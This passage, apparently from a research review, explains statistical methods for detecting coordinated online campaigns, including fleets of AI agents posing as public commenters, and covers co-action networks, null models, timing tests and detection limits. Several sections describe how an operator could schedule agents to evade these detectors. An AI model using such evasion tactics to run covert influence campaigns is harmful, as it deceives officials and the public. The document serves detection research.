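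When a campaign targets investors, price data exist alongside the messages, and the people behind it may also trade. Suppose a group of accounts promotes a little-known share on five days in a year. Investigators search the customer records for anyone who bought the day before each promotion. If a customer bought on 20 of the year's 250 trading days, chosen at random, the probability that they included all five of those days would be

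(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) / (250 × 249 × 248 × 247 × 246) = 0.000002

or about one in 500,000. Among 100,000 equally active customers, luck would produce 0.2 such cases on average. The search is much easier than looking for two customers who trade together, because 100,000 customers form almost five billion pairs. The dates of the promotions do most of the work.

A suspicious buyer might still have an innocent explanation, such as company news that prompted both the purchases and the next day's posts. To make a case, investigators would have to connect the buyer to the accounts that posted. A broker's records don't include social media usernames, so investigators would need to ask the social network who controlled the accounts. The method also fails if the organiser never trades, for example because the aim is to damage a competitor. Price data therefore help most with campaigns that resemble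 a pump-and-dump, and much less with other attempts to sway investors.

### Identifiers for people and for agents

Several proposals would give online accounts something like a market's customer identifier. Schroeder and colleagues suggest "verified-yet-anonymous" posting. In one version, a trusted body checks a person's identity once and issues a digital credential. The person's device uses the credential to create a pseudonym, and the website can confirm that each person has only one pseudonym without learning who they are. The operator in the consultation example would then need 50 people's credentials to run 50 accounts.

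The design trades privacy against detection. If the pseudonym changes with every consultation, nobody can compile a list of one person's political concerns or count how often two accounts appear together. A permanent pseudonym allows that count, but lets anyone who identifies the person once read everything they have submitted.

An identifier for AI agents would work differently. Each operator would register its agents, and each agent would attach a digital signature to its messages, which the website could check against the register. An official could then immediately see that 50 comments came from one operator. An operator who wanted to deceive the official would leave the signature off, so the scheme would help only if websites also verified their human users. Even then, an operator could pay or persuade real people to lend their accounts. EU DisinfoLab, a research group on disinformation,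 lists campaigns run through verified human accounts among the risks it expects.

Stricter checks exclude people as well as programs. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks create privacy risks, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity to speak safely. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, calls the ballot probably the most verified form of public comment, since nobody can produce 20,000 votes overnight, but notes that a yes-or-no vote is a poor way to settle details such as noise limits.

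On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1159, which forbids anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a human has contacted a government agency, but does not require identifiers. The law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), also states that AI systems are not "persons" entitled to take part in public comment. People may still use AI to help with their own comments, as long as they send about as many as an ordinary person would. An earlier state law against deceptive bots covered only sales and elections.

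The new ban would apply to the operator of the 50 accounts, but officials would have to find the operator first. The law doesn't create a register of agents or require anyone to keep logs. It lets agencies check for hidden AI labels using tools that a separate law requires large AI developers to provide. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes these tools as detecting AI-generated audio, images and video, but most public comments are text. The ban also applies only if AI is used, so if CiviClick's denial is true, the ban would not cover its campaign even if every letter were forged.

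Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy argued that officials could not reliably tell human comments from automated ones without intruding on the commenters, who may legally use an alias at local meetings. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare an inconvenient person to be an AI and ignore them. Lawmakers addressed part of the criticism by protecting people's own use of AI, but the law still sets no standard of proof for deciding that a comment is artificial.

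### Activity logs and access for researchers

Logs would help investigators most if the companies that host AI models kept them and released them only under a legal order. A logged prompt that told 50 agents to pose as farmers would reveal the plan directly. But the logs would also hold millions of private conversations about health, work and politics, which thieves could steal and governments could demand. They would not cover operators who run downloaded models on their own computers.

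Access to data that websites already hold would require less new surveillance. Maani and Gilmore lacked that access when they examined the vaping consultation. They asked the health department for all the responses, and it refused on grounds of cost. They then asked for only the fraudulent ones, and it withheld the technical and demographic data under exemptions for national security and law enforcement. They received only the answers, so they could not check whether the department had classified 90,835 responses correctly. The department's account may well be right, but nobody outside it can estimate how many real people it excluded.

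The European Union has gone further with social media. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request non-public data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. A government's consultation website is not such a platform, so researchers still could not use Article 40 to request data on the official's 10,000 accounts. Schroeder and colleagues propose a wider network, an "AI Influence Observatory", which has not yet been set up. Universities, charities and international bodies would share evidence in a standard form, and vetted researchers could analyse it in secure systems.

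A government could share more data without publishing anyone's details by replacing each internet address with a random code. Researchers could then see which comments came from the same address but not what the address was. The codes would have exposed much of the vaping campaign. But they would also group together everyone in a university hall or a public library, and an unusual comment can identify its author even without a name. Restricting the data to approved researchers reduces the risk of identification, but students who share a connection would still look like one operator.

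## Network signals

Even without owners' names or internet addresses, an investigator has a record of what each account acted on. A co-action occurs when two accounts act on the same item, such as by sharing the same link or commenting on the same draft rule. One co-action means little, but two accounts with a long series of them may have a common operator.

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, turned this idea into a general procedure that researchers still use:

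1. Choose a trace, meaning a kind of behaviour that might give the campaign away, such as sharing links or re-posting messages. Drop accounts that have done it too rarely to judge.
2. Draw a graph with the accounts on one side and the items on the other, and connect each account to every item it used.
3. Remove the items and connect the accounts directly, with a stronger link the more alike their items are. The result is a similarity network.
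4. Delete the weak links, which chance could easily produce.
5. Collect the groups of accounts that the remaining links hold together.

Investigators choose which trace to compare by guessing how the operator works. To look for pump-and-dump schemes on Twitter, Pacheco and colleagues guessed that organisers use software to post from many accounts at about the same time. They collected messages about 25 vulnerable cryptocurrencies from January 2017 to January 2019, divided the period into half-hour slots and treated each slot as an item. Two accounts that posted in the same half-hours therefore counted as similar, regardless of what they wrote. The researchers kept only accounts with at least eight messages, and only the strongest 0.5% of links between accounts.

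Several of the resulting groups promoted coins with hints of inside knowledge. In one week of December 2017, the prices of three coins jumped after large volumes of synchronised posts about them. This does not show that the posts caused the jumps, because such coins are volatile anyway. Precision in detecting pumps was low, because many of the groups were coordinated advertisers or spammers whose messages had nothing to do with cryptocurrencies.

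The same procedure can also flag people who are coordinating openly. In tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections, Pacheco and colleagues linked accounts that posted identical sequences of hashtags. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president whenever gun violence killed someone. The researchers recommend that a person inspect every group before drawing conclusions.

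### Why a rare link counts for more

Half the commenters on a farming rule might cite the same front-page news story, so two accounts that both cite it have little in common. Two accounts that both cite an obscure technical report are more interesting. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, measure the rarity of an item *j* by its inverse document frequency:

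idfⱼ = ln(1 + N / nⱼ)

Here *N* is the number of accounts and *n*ⱼ is the number that used the item. If account *a* used the item *c*ₐⱼ times, the item's weight for that account is

xₐⱼ = cₐⱼ × idfⱼ

This weighting is known as TF-IDF, for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". The cosine similarity of accounts *a* and *b* then compares their weights across all items:

similarity = Σ xₐⱼ x_bⱼ / (√Σ xₐⱼ² × √Σ x_bⱼ²)

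It is 0 if the accounts share no items and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions.

Suppose three of the 10,000 accounts in the consultation example, A, B and C, each cite three links once:

| Link | Accounts citing it | idf | Cited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-page news story | 5,000 | 1.10 | A, B and C |
| Obscure technical report | 10 | 6.91 | A and B |
| Farming union's briefing | 500 | 3.04 | A and C |
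| Government leaflet | 500 | 3.04 | B and C |

Every pair has two links in common. Without the weights, every pair would have a similarity of 2/3, or 0.67. With them, the results are

A and B: (1.10² + 6.91²) / (1.10² + 6.91² + 3.04²) = 0.84

A and C: (1.10² + 3.04²) / (√(1.10² + 6.91² + 3.04²) × √(1.10² + 3.04² + 3.04²)) = 0.31

B and C also score 0.31. The technical report contributes 47.7 to the top line for A and B, while the news story contributes only 1.2.

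### Why a fixed threshold misleads

Even after weighting, analysts must decide how similar two accounts must be before the link between them is suspicious. Many studies keep a fixed share of the strongest links, but this rule always keeps some links, even when nobody has coordinated. If all of the almost 50 million pairs in the consultation example had some similarity, the strongest 0.5% would be about 250,000 links, but the operator's 50 accounts form only 1,225 pairs.

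*Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) kept only the top one in 100,000 links and found 11 groups with 541 accounts in 4.5 million tweets, most of which engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. In the consultation example, that cutoff would leave about 500 links, too few to include all the operator's pairs. The right percentage depends on how many accounts are coordinated, which is what the investigator is trying to find out.

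Thresholds on the similarity score are also unreliable. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, tested cut-offs from earlier studies against state-backed campaigns that Twitter had already identified. Across five traces, the average AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.61, at best little better than chance. Using knowledge of which accounts belonged to the campaigns to choose the cut-offs raised the range to between 0.52 and 0.72, but an investigator facing a new campaign doesn't have that information.

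One reason is that busy accounts look alike. Imagine 40 equally popular hashtags and two independent accounts that each pick one at random *k* times. Their similarity will be roughly

k / (k + 39)

If two accounts pick hashtags at random from the same short list, their similarity can rise from 0.20 after ten picks each to 0.93 after 500, because by then both have used every hashtag about equally often. Silva and colleagues found a similar pattern in hashtags from a Cuban campaign and a set of comparison accounts, where the similarity expected by chance rose from about 0.2 for pairs with ten uses each to above 0.9 for pairs with 500. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore flag nearly every pair of busy accounts and miss many pairs of quiet accounts whose overlap is unlikely to be chance.

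Differences in how popular consultations are cause a similar error, as busy trading days can in the test for investors. If 20 consultations out of 200 attract half of everyone's comments, two independent accounts with 20 comments each share 5.6 consultations on average, compared with 2 if all consultations were equally popular. About one pair in 14 shares eight or more, compared with one in 7,000 under equal popularity.

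*Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media* (Ng and Iamnitchi, 2023) compares each link between two accounts with the strength expected from those accounts' other links, rather than applying a single threshold to the whole network. It keeps a link only if it is stronger than expected at about the 1% significance level. This accounts for differences in activity, but the network it works on no longer includes the items behind the links.

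### Shuffling the items

Silva and colleagues, writing in October 2026, build their null model from a list with one row for each time an account used an item. One column names the account and the other names the item. They shuffle only the item column, which randomizes who used what but preserves each account's number of uses and each item's popularity. The similarity between two accounts in the shuffled data shows how alike they would be if they had drawn independently from what everyone was sharing.

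Repeating the full calculation for every shuffle would take too long, so the researchers approximate it. For each combination of activity levels, they draw random items from the list 100,000 times and record the similarity each time. If β of these random similarities are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + β) / (1 + 100,000)

This turns the question from "how similar are these accounts?" into "how unusual is that similarity for accounts this active, sharing items this popular?"

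Two pairs of accounts in the Cuban data show why the change matters. Both pairs had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, because accounts with so little activity would rarely be this similar by chance. The more active pair had a p-value above 0.9, because most random pairs of equally active accounts would be even more similar.

Silva and colleagues conclude that the quiet pair is likely coordinated and the busy pair is not. The second conclusion goes too far, because a high p-value means only that the hashtags provide no evidence of coordination. Two accounts with the same operator would also have a high p-value if they posted mostly popular hashtags.

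The test that linked Nokia investors allowed for how often each investor traded but treated all trading days alike. Catalano and Mantegna (2026) compared that kind of null model with stricter ones in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, using data from genetics, trade and cooking. They showed that when the network is sparse, the simple model's error in expected overlap comes mainly from ignoring that some items are more popular than others. Silva and colleagues' method corrects for this, although its random draws preserve each item's popularity only on average.

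The null model ignores topics and communities, so two beekeepers who share articles about pesticides can still look coordinated. It also ignores when accounts acted, which other null models consider. Its popularity estimates come from data that include the campaign. If an operator's accounts dominate the data, the items they share will count as popular, and sharing them will no longer look surprising.

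The number of random draws also keeps any p-value from falling below about 0.00001, and among 50 million independent pairs, about 500 would reach that minimum by chance. To pass the Bonferroni correction at an error rate of 0.01, a pair would need a p-value of 0.0000000002, which would take at least five billion draws. In a search this large, the p-values can be used to rank pairs by suspicion but not to confirm any of them.

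### Combining traces across nine campaigns

A campaign that avoids one trace may leave another. Luceri and colleagues found that shared links connected 94% of the accounts in Russian campaigns but only 44% of those in a Cuban one, while re-posts connected 59% of the Russian accounts and 94% of the Cuban ones. When they combined five traces, counting two accounts as connected if any one trace connected them, the network captured between 84% and 97% of the accounts in each country's campaigns.

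Luceri and colleagues then ranked accounts by eigenvector centrality, which gives a high score to accounts linked to many other well-linked accounts. In the combined network, this raised the average AUC to 0.83. Part of the improvement may be due to the campaign accounts having more tweets in the data, since accounts with more tweets have more chances to resemble others. Twitter had released everything the campaign accounts posted, while the researchers had at most 100 tweets from each comparison account. In the Cuban data, that came to about 9,500 tweets per campaign account and fewer than 50 per comparison account.

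Silva and colleagues' p-values are meant to remove that advantage. The researchers tested them on nine campaigns that platforms had identified, using re-posts, hashtags and links as traces. They tried eight combinations of two ways to score a pair of accounts and four ways to score a single account. A pair's score was either the smallest of its p-values across the traces or the product of those p-values. An account's score was its smallest pair score, the product of its scores with all its partners, the number of partners with whom it scored below 0.05, or its eigenvector centrality among those partners.

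Multiplying at both stages gave the best average AUC, about 0.75. The table compares it with two of the others. The second column gives the number of campaign accounts active enough for the method to score.

| Campaign | Campaign accounts scored | Smallest p-value throughout | Multiplied throughout | Multiplied, then eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 of 578 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
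| Cuba | 428 of 503 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Ecuador | 227 of 786 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| UAE | 2,822 of 3,658 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Iran 3 | 173 of 210 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| China 1 | 124 of 699 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Iran 4 | 227 of 2,519 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Iran 1 | 313 of 660 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Iran 6 | 148 of 209 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

The best method separated the Venezuelan accounts from the others almost perfectly but did worse than chance on Iran 6, with an AUC of 0.34. On Iran 6, a comparison account looked more suspicious than a campaign account about two times in three. The researchers don't explain this result. They had chosen comparison accounts that posted about related topics on related dates, so perhaps those accounts shared more with each other than the Iranian accounts did. Reversing the ranking would have done better than chance here, but an investigator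 without labels couldn't know to do it.

No combination performed best on every campaign, and Silva and colleagues decline to recommend one. The 0.75 also slightly overstates performance, because it is the best of eight results and was picked after seeing them all.

The scores leave out accounts that were too inactive to assess. About half of the campaign accounts but only 3.5% of the comparison accounts passed the activity filters, so the two groups ended up almost equal in size. In the consultation, the operator's 50 accounts would be 0.5% of the total. Even with an AUC of 0.75 there, an operator account would rank below about 2,500 organic accounts on average.

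### Why multiplied p-values are not probabilities

Suppose two accounts have p-values of 0.05 for both hashtags and links. The product is 0.0025, which looks like odds of one in 400. But the product of two numbers below 1 is often small. If the two p-values are independent and the null model is right, the probability of a product of *t* or less is

t × (1 − ln t)

For *t* = 0.0025, that is 0.017, or about one in 57. The difference grows with every further p-value in the product.

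That formula can't correct the figure because the traces aren't independent. A tweet that contains a campaign's link may also contain its hashtag, so copying one tweet can lower both p-values. If two traces carry exactly the same information and each has a p-value of 0.01, the product is 0.0001, but the combined p-value should still be 0.01. Partners overlap too. If B and C behave almost identically, an account that resembles B will also resemble C, and the product counts the resemblance twice.

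Taking the smallest p-value doesn't solve the problem. With three independent traces, at least one falls below 0.05 by chance 14% of the time, and an account with hundreds of partners has hundreds of opportunities for a low value. Silva and colleagues use their pair and account scores only for ranking and say that neither is calibrated, so a score of 0.01 does not correspond to a 1% chance of any particular event.

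Ranking accounts by multiplying their partners' p-values has its own weakness, because the score partly reflects how many accounts each one shares anything with, and active people share things with more accounts. An account with 17 unremarkable partners, each with a p-value of 0.5, gets a product of 0.0000076, so it looks more suspicious than an account with a single partner at the lowest possible p-value, 0.00001. This can't fully explain the good results, because counting only the partners below 0.05 worked about as well. But it would be misleading to present a multiplied score to an official as the odds that a commenter is innocent.

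### What accounts must do to be found

All these methods need accounts to act repeatedly on items that others also use. Silva and colleagues required at least ten posts with a given trace, ten different items, and ten accounts using each item. These thresholds excluded 91% of the accounts in the campaign labelled Iran 4 before the test began. Lower thresholds would admit more accounts, but each would have so few actions that chance could explain most overlaps.

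*TeleTwin* (2026) notes that most coordination detectors rely on identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or close timing. AI agents can easily avoid these. Pacheco and colleagues expected operators to paraphrase their messages with language models but keep the hashtags, because a campaign needs them to reach its audience. But a consultation comment reaches the official without a hashtag. If the 50 agents also cite no web pages, or each cite different ones, the networks of shared links and hashtags will be empty.

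The agents still have to address something. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (Weber and Neumann, 2021) also links accounts that mention the same people or join the same conversation. In consultations, the equivalent would be to link accounts that reply to the same commenter, object to the same clause, or choose the same consultations out of the 200 on offer.

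In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) applied this approach to AI agents on Moltbook. They looked for posts on which at least five agents commented or voted within ten minutes, and found 5,479 such bursts in 30 days, with an average of almost nine agents in each. This method doesn't need links or hashtags, but a popular post can attract five agents in ten minutes without any coordination. The researchers could check their results only against the platform's spam flags, which they warn are not reliable labels.

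Some operators on Moltbook leave obvious traces. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for identical posts under different names, matching hours of activity, names that differ only in a number, and agents that reply to themselves. Of 27,270 agents, 13.7% showed at least one of these signs. This figure is not an estimate of how many agents share an operator, because an agent that replies to itself isn't evidence of a second agent.

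A careful operator could evade the co-action test. Suppose the operator wants to place five comments in each of 40 consultations. With 50 accounts, each has to comment only four times, and the operator can schedule them so that no two accounts appear together more than once. A single shared consultation doesn't prove coordination, since about 8% of pairs of independent accounts that each comment four times would also share one.

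The rota still leaves a weak signal in the group as a whole. The operator's 50 accounts form 1,225 pairs, of which 400 would share a consultation, compared with about 96 expected by chance if all consultations were equally popular. An investigator who already suspected these accounts would notice the excess at once. But each pair looks ordinary on its own, so finding the 50 among 10,000 accounts would require evidence from when they posted or what their comments meant.

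## Timing signals and the smallest group that can be found

The operator's rota keeps any two accounts from appearing together often, but the operator still has to choose when each account posts. If a program sends five comments on one draft rule at 14:00, their timing links accounts that may have little else in common. Unlike buyers who place rush orders, commenters have no reason to hurry, so an investigator must decide how close together two comments must be to look suspicious.

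### How the time window decides what turns up

The usual method links two accounts if they act on the same item within a fixed time window, say five minutes. Suppose 500 independent people each comment once on a draft rule, at random times during a 30-day consultation. Of the 124,750 possible pairs, about 29 will comment within five minutes of each other by chance. With a one-day window, the number rises to about 8,200. A short window therefore creates few false links, but it misses an operator who leaves an hour between comments.

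*Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) tested time windows from ten seconds to one day on 14 known campaigns. The study linked accounts that re-posted the same message within the window, then used a standard algorithm to divide the network into groups. With the shortest windows, groups made up mostly of campaign accounts often contained hardly any other accounts. With longer windows, those groups included more ordinary users who had re-posted the same messages.

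Short windows worked only for some campaigns. In those labelled Egypt–UAE and Ghana–Nigeria, more than 80% of short windows contained a group made up mostly of campaign accounts. In the Armenian campaign and one of the Venezuelan ones, almost none did. The reported figures also overstate the method's precision, because Panayiotou and colleagues calculated them only from windows in which such a group appeared, leaving out windows that contained only false leads.

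Fixed windows can also separate two posts made minutes apart, such as at 11:59 and 12:01. Overlapping windows should fix this, but they barely changed precision or recall. However, the researchers had already merged each pair of neighbouring windows before looking for groups, which may have repaired most of the splits.

Very short windows catch crude automation. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found four accounts on Moltbook that produced 32% of all comments in the data and were coordinated to within a second. But *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a five-second rule flagged only 27 of 174,458 agents there. It also found that 66% of the agents triggered at least one of four signals, which included the five-second rule, bursts of activity and duplicated content. Nobody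 knows how many of these agents had a common operator.

Agents on timers can also be regular without being simultaneous. Many Moltbook agents check the site every four hours or more. Li measured each agent's regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between its posts by the average interval. The result is 0 for a perfect timer and about 1 for posts at random moments. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign that they were running on their own, and 55% scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human prompting. A regular rhythm suggests a timer but not necessarily coordination, because thousands of unconnected people may use the same default setting. If one operator starts two agents' four-hour timers 90 minutes apart, the agents may never post within five minutes of each other.

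### Giving closer actions more weight

Instead of a cut-off, an investigator can let the strength of a link fade as the gap between two actions grows. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, gave each shared action the weight

e^(−βΔt) / (n_item − 1)

Here Δt is the time between the two accounts' actions, β sets how fast the weight fades, and n_item is the number of accounts that used the item. If the weight halves every hour and 11 accounts used the item, two actions an hour apart add 0.5/10 = 0.05 to the link, and two actions a day apart add almost nothing.

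The researchers compared 20 methods, including versions of their own, on 26 known campaigns. They ranked the methods by weighted precision, roughly the average precision of the groups in which campaign accounts ended up. Their method, applied to four kinds of action at once, had the best average rank, 3.1. A rule that links accounts re-posting the same message within a set time had an average rank of 13.7 with a limit of 10 seconds, 12.8 with 30 seconds and 11.1 with 60 seconds.

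Someone still has to choose β. The researchers picked the value that divided the network most sharply into groups, but random networks can also divide sharply. The weight also doesn't show whether two independent accounts would often have acted as close together in time.

### Measuring the gaps themselves

Three of the same researchers addressed this in October 2026. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, test each pair of accounts without a window:

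1. For each item that both accounts acted on, they measure the time from every action by one account to the next action by the other, in both directions, and average these gaps.
2. They randomise the times of the actions 100 times, without changing which accounts acted on which items. If *r* of the 100 random versions have an average gap at least as short as the real one, the p-value for that item is (r + 1)/101.
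3. They combine the p-values of all the items that the pair shared, using Fisher's method.

Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of *m* independent p-values:

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ)

If the null model is right, *X* follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, which gives the combined p-value. Suppose two accounts commented on the same three consultations, and 4, 3 and 9 of the random versions had gaps as short as the real ones. The p-values are 0.050, 0.040 and 0.099. Their product is 0.0002, but treating that as a probability would exaggerate the evidence. *X* is 17.1, so the combined p-value is 0.009, or about one in 110. This makes the pair fairly suspicious, even though none of the three coincidences is remarkable on its own.

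The method tests only timing, so it will not flag two accounts that choose the same 20 obscure consultations but comment at unrelated times. The null model of Silva and colleagues has the opposite limitation, since it tests which items the accounts chose but not when they acted.

### Four definitions of chance

The result depends on how the researchers randomise the times. Iannucci and colleagues compare four null models, and each one preserves a different pattern that could bring independent accounts together. The table applies them to two accounts that each comment once on the same rule, three minutes apart:

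| What the null model preserves | How it redraws the time of an action | Assumption in the example | Chance of a gap this short |
|---|---|---|---|
| The period of that kind of activity | Anywhere between the first and last action of that kind in the data | The data cover one year | 1 in 88,000 |
| Each account's active period | Anywhere between the account's own first and last actions | Both accounts were active for the same 30 days | 1 in 7,200 |
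| Each account's daily rhythm | On the same date, at an hour when the account usually acts on that day of the week | Both usually comment between 9 and 10 a.m. | 1 in 10 |
| The item's burst of popularity | At a time when some account acted on the same item | 40% of the comments arrived in the same three minutes, after a newsletter went out | At least 1 in 6 |

With only 100 random versions, the p-value cannot fall below 1/101, so the first two models would both give about 0.01. The last two would show nothing unusual, which would be correct if the two commenters were merely early risers or readers of the newsletter.

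It would be the wrong answer if the operator had scheduled the comments for 9 a.m., or if the operator's own accounts had caused the burst. A stricter null model removes more ordinary synchrony, but it can remove the coordination too. The burst model does this in the extreme case where only two accounts shared a link, once each. It redraws both times from the two real ones, so each of the 100 random gaps is either zero or equal to the real gap. None is longer than the real gap, so the p-value is always 1, even if the accounts posted a second apart. Many links and posts in the researchers' data had exactly two users, because the data contained only a sample of ordinary accounts.

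The looser models have the opposite fault of making ordinary accounts look synchronised too. The first two did this in almost every dataset, because people sleep at night and react to the same news. The daily-rhythm model did it less, but still overstated the synchrony between people who responded soon after a new post appeared. None of the four models accounts for both daily rhythms and bursts.

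### How strong the signal has to be

Iannucci and colleagues then ask how large or how synchronised a group has to be before anyone could find it. They turn each pair's p-value into a score:

Y = −ln p − 1

Independent pairs score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A p-value of 0.05 gives a score of 2. The signal strength μ is the average score of pairs inside the coordinated group, *k* is the number of accounts in the group, and *n* is the total number of accounts.

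An investigator can put the scores in a table with a row and a column for every account. In the consultation example, the 50 accounts form a 50 × 50 block of raised scores in a 10,000 × 10,000 table. The block's rows and columns are scattered through the table, so nobody can see it by looking. Mathematicians call finding such a block the planted submatrix problem, and they have worked out when it can be solved.

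Below the information-theoretic boundary, no test can reliably tell whether the table contains such a block, however much computing power it uses. To a close approximation, this boundary is the smaller of two values:

√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) and √2 × n / k²

For 50 accounts among 10,000, these are 0.47 and 5.66, so detection is impossible below about 0.47. "Impossible" here means that for every test, the probability of a false alarm and the probability of a miss add up to at least 0.34, compared with 1 for never raising an alarm.

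Two fast tests set the level above which detection is easy. The sum test adds up all the scores in the table. Ten thousand accounts form almost 50 million pairs, whose random variation comes to about 7,071, while the group's 1,225 pairs add 1,225μ. The sum boundary is the signal at which the two are equal:

√(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)) = 7,071 / 1,225 = 5.77

The spectral test uses the table's largest eigenvalue, a number that rises when a set of accounts all have high scores with each other. It works above

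√n / (k − 1) = 100 / 49 = 2.04

The lower of the two applies, so a group of 50 is easy to detect above about 2.04. For other group sizes among 10,000 accounts, the formulas give these values:

| Accounts in the group | Detection impossible below | Detection easy above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.24 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 2.04 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The value of 1.24 is too high because the approximation is poor for very small groups. Solving the researchers' exact equation for ten accounts gives about 0.91, so detection is provably impossible only below that level.

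A signal of 2.04 is weak. In the researchers' model, half of the group's pairs would then have p-values above 0.12, which would not look suspicious in isolation. The group is detectable because its 1,225 pairs all lean in the same direction. A group of ten has only 45 pairs, so each pair needs a much stronger signal. With 100 random versions per item, a single shared consultation can give a pair a score of at most 3.62. A group of ten would reach 11.1 only if its pairs typically shared at least five consultations and commented at almost the same time in each.

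Some campaigns in the research data are this small. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, built networks of re-posts around known campaigns and removed the weak links. One Russian campaign had seven accounts left among 10,141, and one Chinese campaign had 150 among 11,765. By the formulas, the signal would have to be above 16.8 for the seven accounts to be easy to detect, and above 0.73 for the 150.

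A tip makes a group much easier to detect. An investigator with a list of 50 suspects can ignore the other accounts and add up the scores of the 1,225 pairs on the list. If the pairs are independent, a signal of only 0.09 per pair would put the total three standard deviations above what chance predicts.

### The range between impossible and easy

Between 0.47 and 2.04, the only known test that might find the group of 50 tries every possible set of 50 accounts. There are about 3 × 10¹³⁵ such sets, so no computer could finish. This search has been proven to work only above about 0.66, and nobody knows whether any test would succeed between 0.47 and 0.66.

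Iannucci and colleagues call this range "hard". The argument for this rests partly on the planted clique conjecture, which is unproved. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all linked to each other. The conjecture holds that no fast algorithm can find a clique hidden in a large random network of n points if the clique has far fewer than √n members. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) notes that decades of effort have produced no such algorithm. Cryptographers trust the conjecture enough to build on it, as in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026).

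For groups of at least √n accounts, here 100, the conjecture implies that no fast test can work far below the sum boundary. It implies much less about smaller groups, because the researchers' proof covers only very weak signals for them. For the operator's 50 accounts, "hard" therefore means only that the sum and spectral tests fail, and a better algorithm might succeed.

### What the limits assume

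The formulas describe an idealised case:

- The scores of different pairs are independent.
- The null model correctly describes ordinary accounts.
- There is one coordinated group, and all its pairs are equally synchronised on average.
- The investigator knows how many accounts the group has.
- Every pair of accounts has a score.

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. Someone who comments on every new consultation within an hour of its opening will be close in time to everyone else who does the same, so one habit raises thousands of scores together. A few dozen such people would form a block of high scores even if they had never been in contact.

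The last assumption makes the limits too pessimistic. Most pairs never act on the same item, and Iannucci and colleagues give those pairs a score of 0. This removes random variation, so a weaker signal may be enough.

Under the rota, only 400 of the operator's 1,225 pairs of accounts ever meet, each of them once. If the five accounts in each consultation always comment within minutes of each other, those 400 pairs score about 3.62 each and the average over all the pairs is 1.18, which is in the hard range according to the formulas. But if all 10,000 accounts commented only four times each, only about 8% of all pairs would have a score, and the spectral boundary would fall from 2.04 to roughly 0.57. The spectral test should then find a group that the co-action test missed. The operator could prevent this by spreading the five comments at random over the weeks of the consultation, which would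 bring the average score back to about 0. The delay would not reduce the comments' influence, because a late comment normally counts as much as an early one.

### Why combining signals helps less than it should

Coordinated accounts may share the same links, use the same hashtags and reply to the same people. Suppose a group shows the same signal μ in each of *M* kinds of action, and the scores for each kind are independent. Adding a pair's scores multiplies their mean by *M* but their standard deviation by only √*M*, because random errors partly cancel out. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore grows by a factor of √*M*, and every detection limit is divided by √*M*.

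With four kinds of action, the limits for the group of 50 would halve, from 0.47 to 0.23 and from 2.04 to 1.02. Combining all four could therefore reveal a campaign that is undetectable in any one of them.

Iannucci and colleagues tested this on seven kinds of action: using a hashtag, sharing a link, mentioning an account, replying to a post, replying to an account, re-posting a post and re-posting an account. Seven equal signals should lower the limits by a factor of 2.6. The actual gain was smaller, for two reasons. In a typical campaign, a pair of accounts could be compared on only 1.34 of the seven kinds on average. Different parts of a campaign also used different kinds of action, so adding the kinds together mixed the strongest signal with weaker ones.

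Pooling the p-values from all seven kinds of action moved campaigns towards the easy range, and 18 to 23 of the 26 fell within it, depending on the null model. Every one of these was already easy in at least one kind of action, but pooling means an investigator doesn't have to guess in advance which kind will reveal the campaign.

### Results on 26 campaigns

To name the members of a group, the researchers ranked accounts by the table's main eigenvector, which works like eigenvector centrality. They selected the top-ranked accounts and compared them with the platform's list of campaign accounts, using the F1 score:

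F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector that flagged 80 accounts in the consultation example has a precision of 50% and a recall of 80%, which gives it an F1 of 0.62.

Each case in the table below is one campaign, analyzed using either one kind of action or all seven kinds pooled. There are 199 cases with usable data. The F1 scores cover only single kinds of action.

| What the null model preserves | Average signal of campaign pairs | Cases predicted to be easy | Median F1 |
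|---|---|---|---|
| The period of that kind of activity | 3.43 | 84% | 0.36 |
| Each account's active period | 2.57 | 81% | 0.40 |
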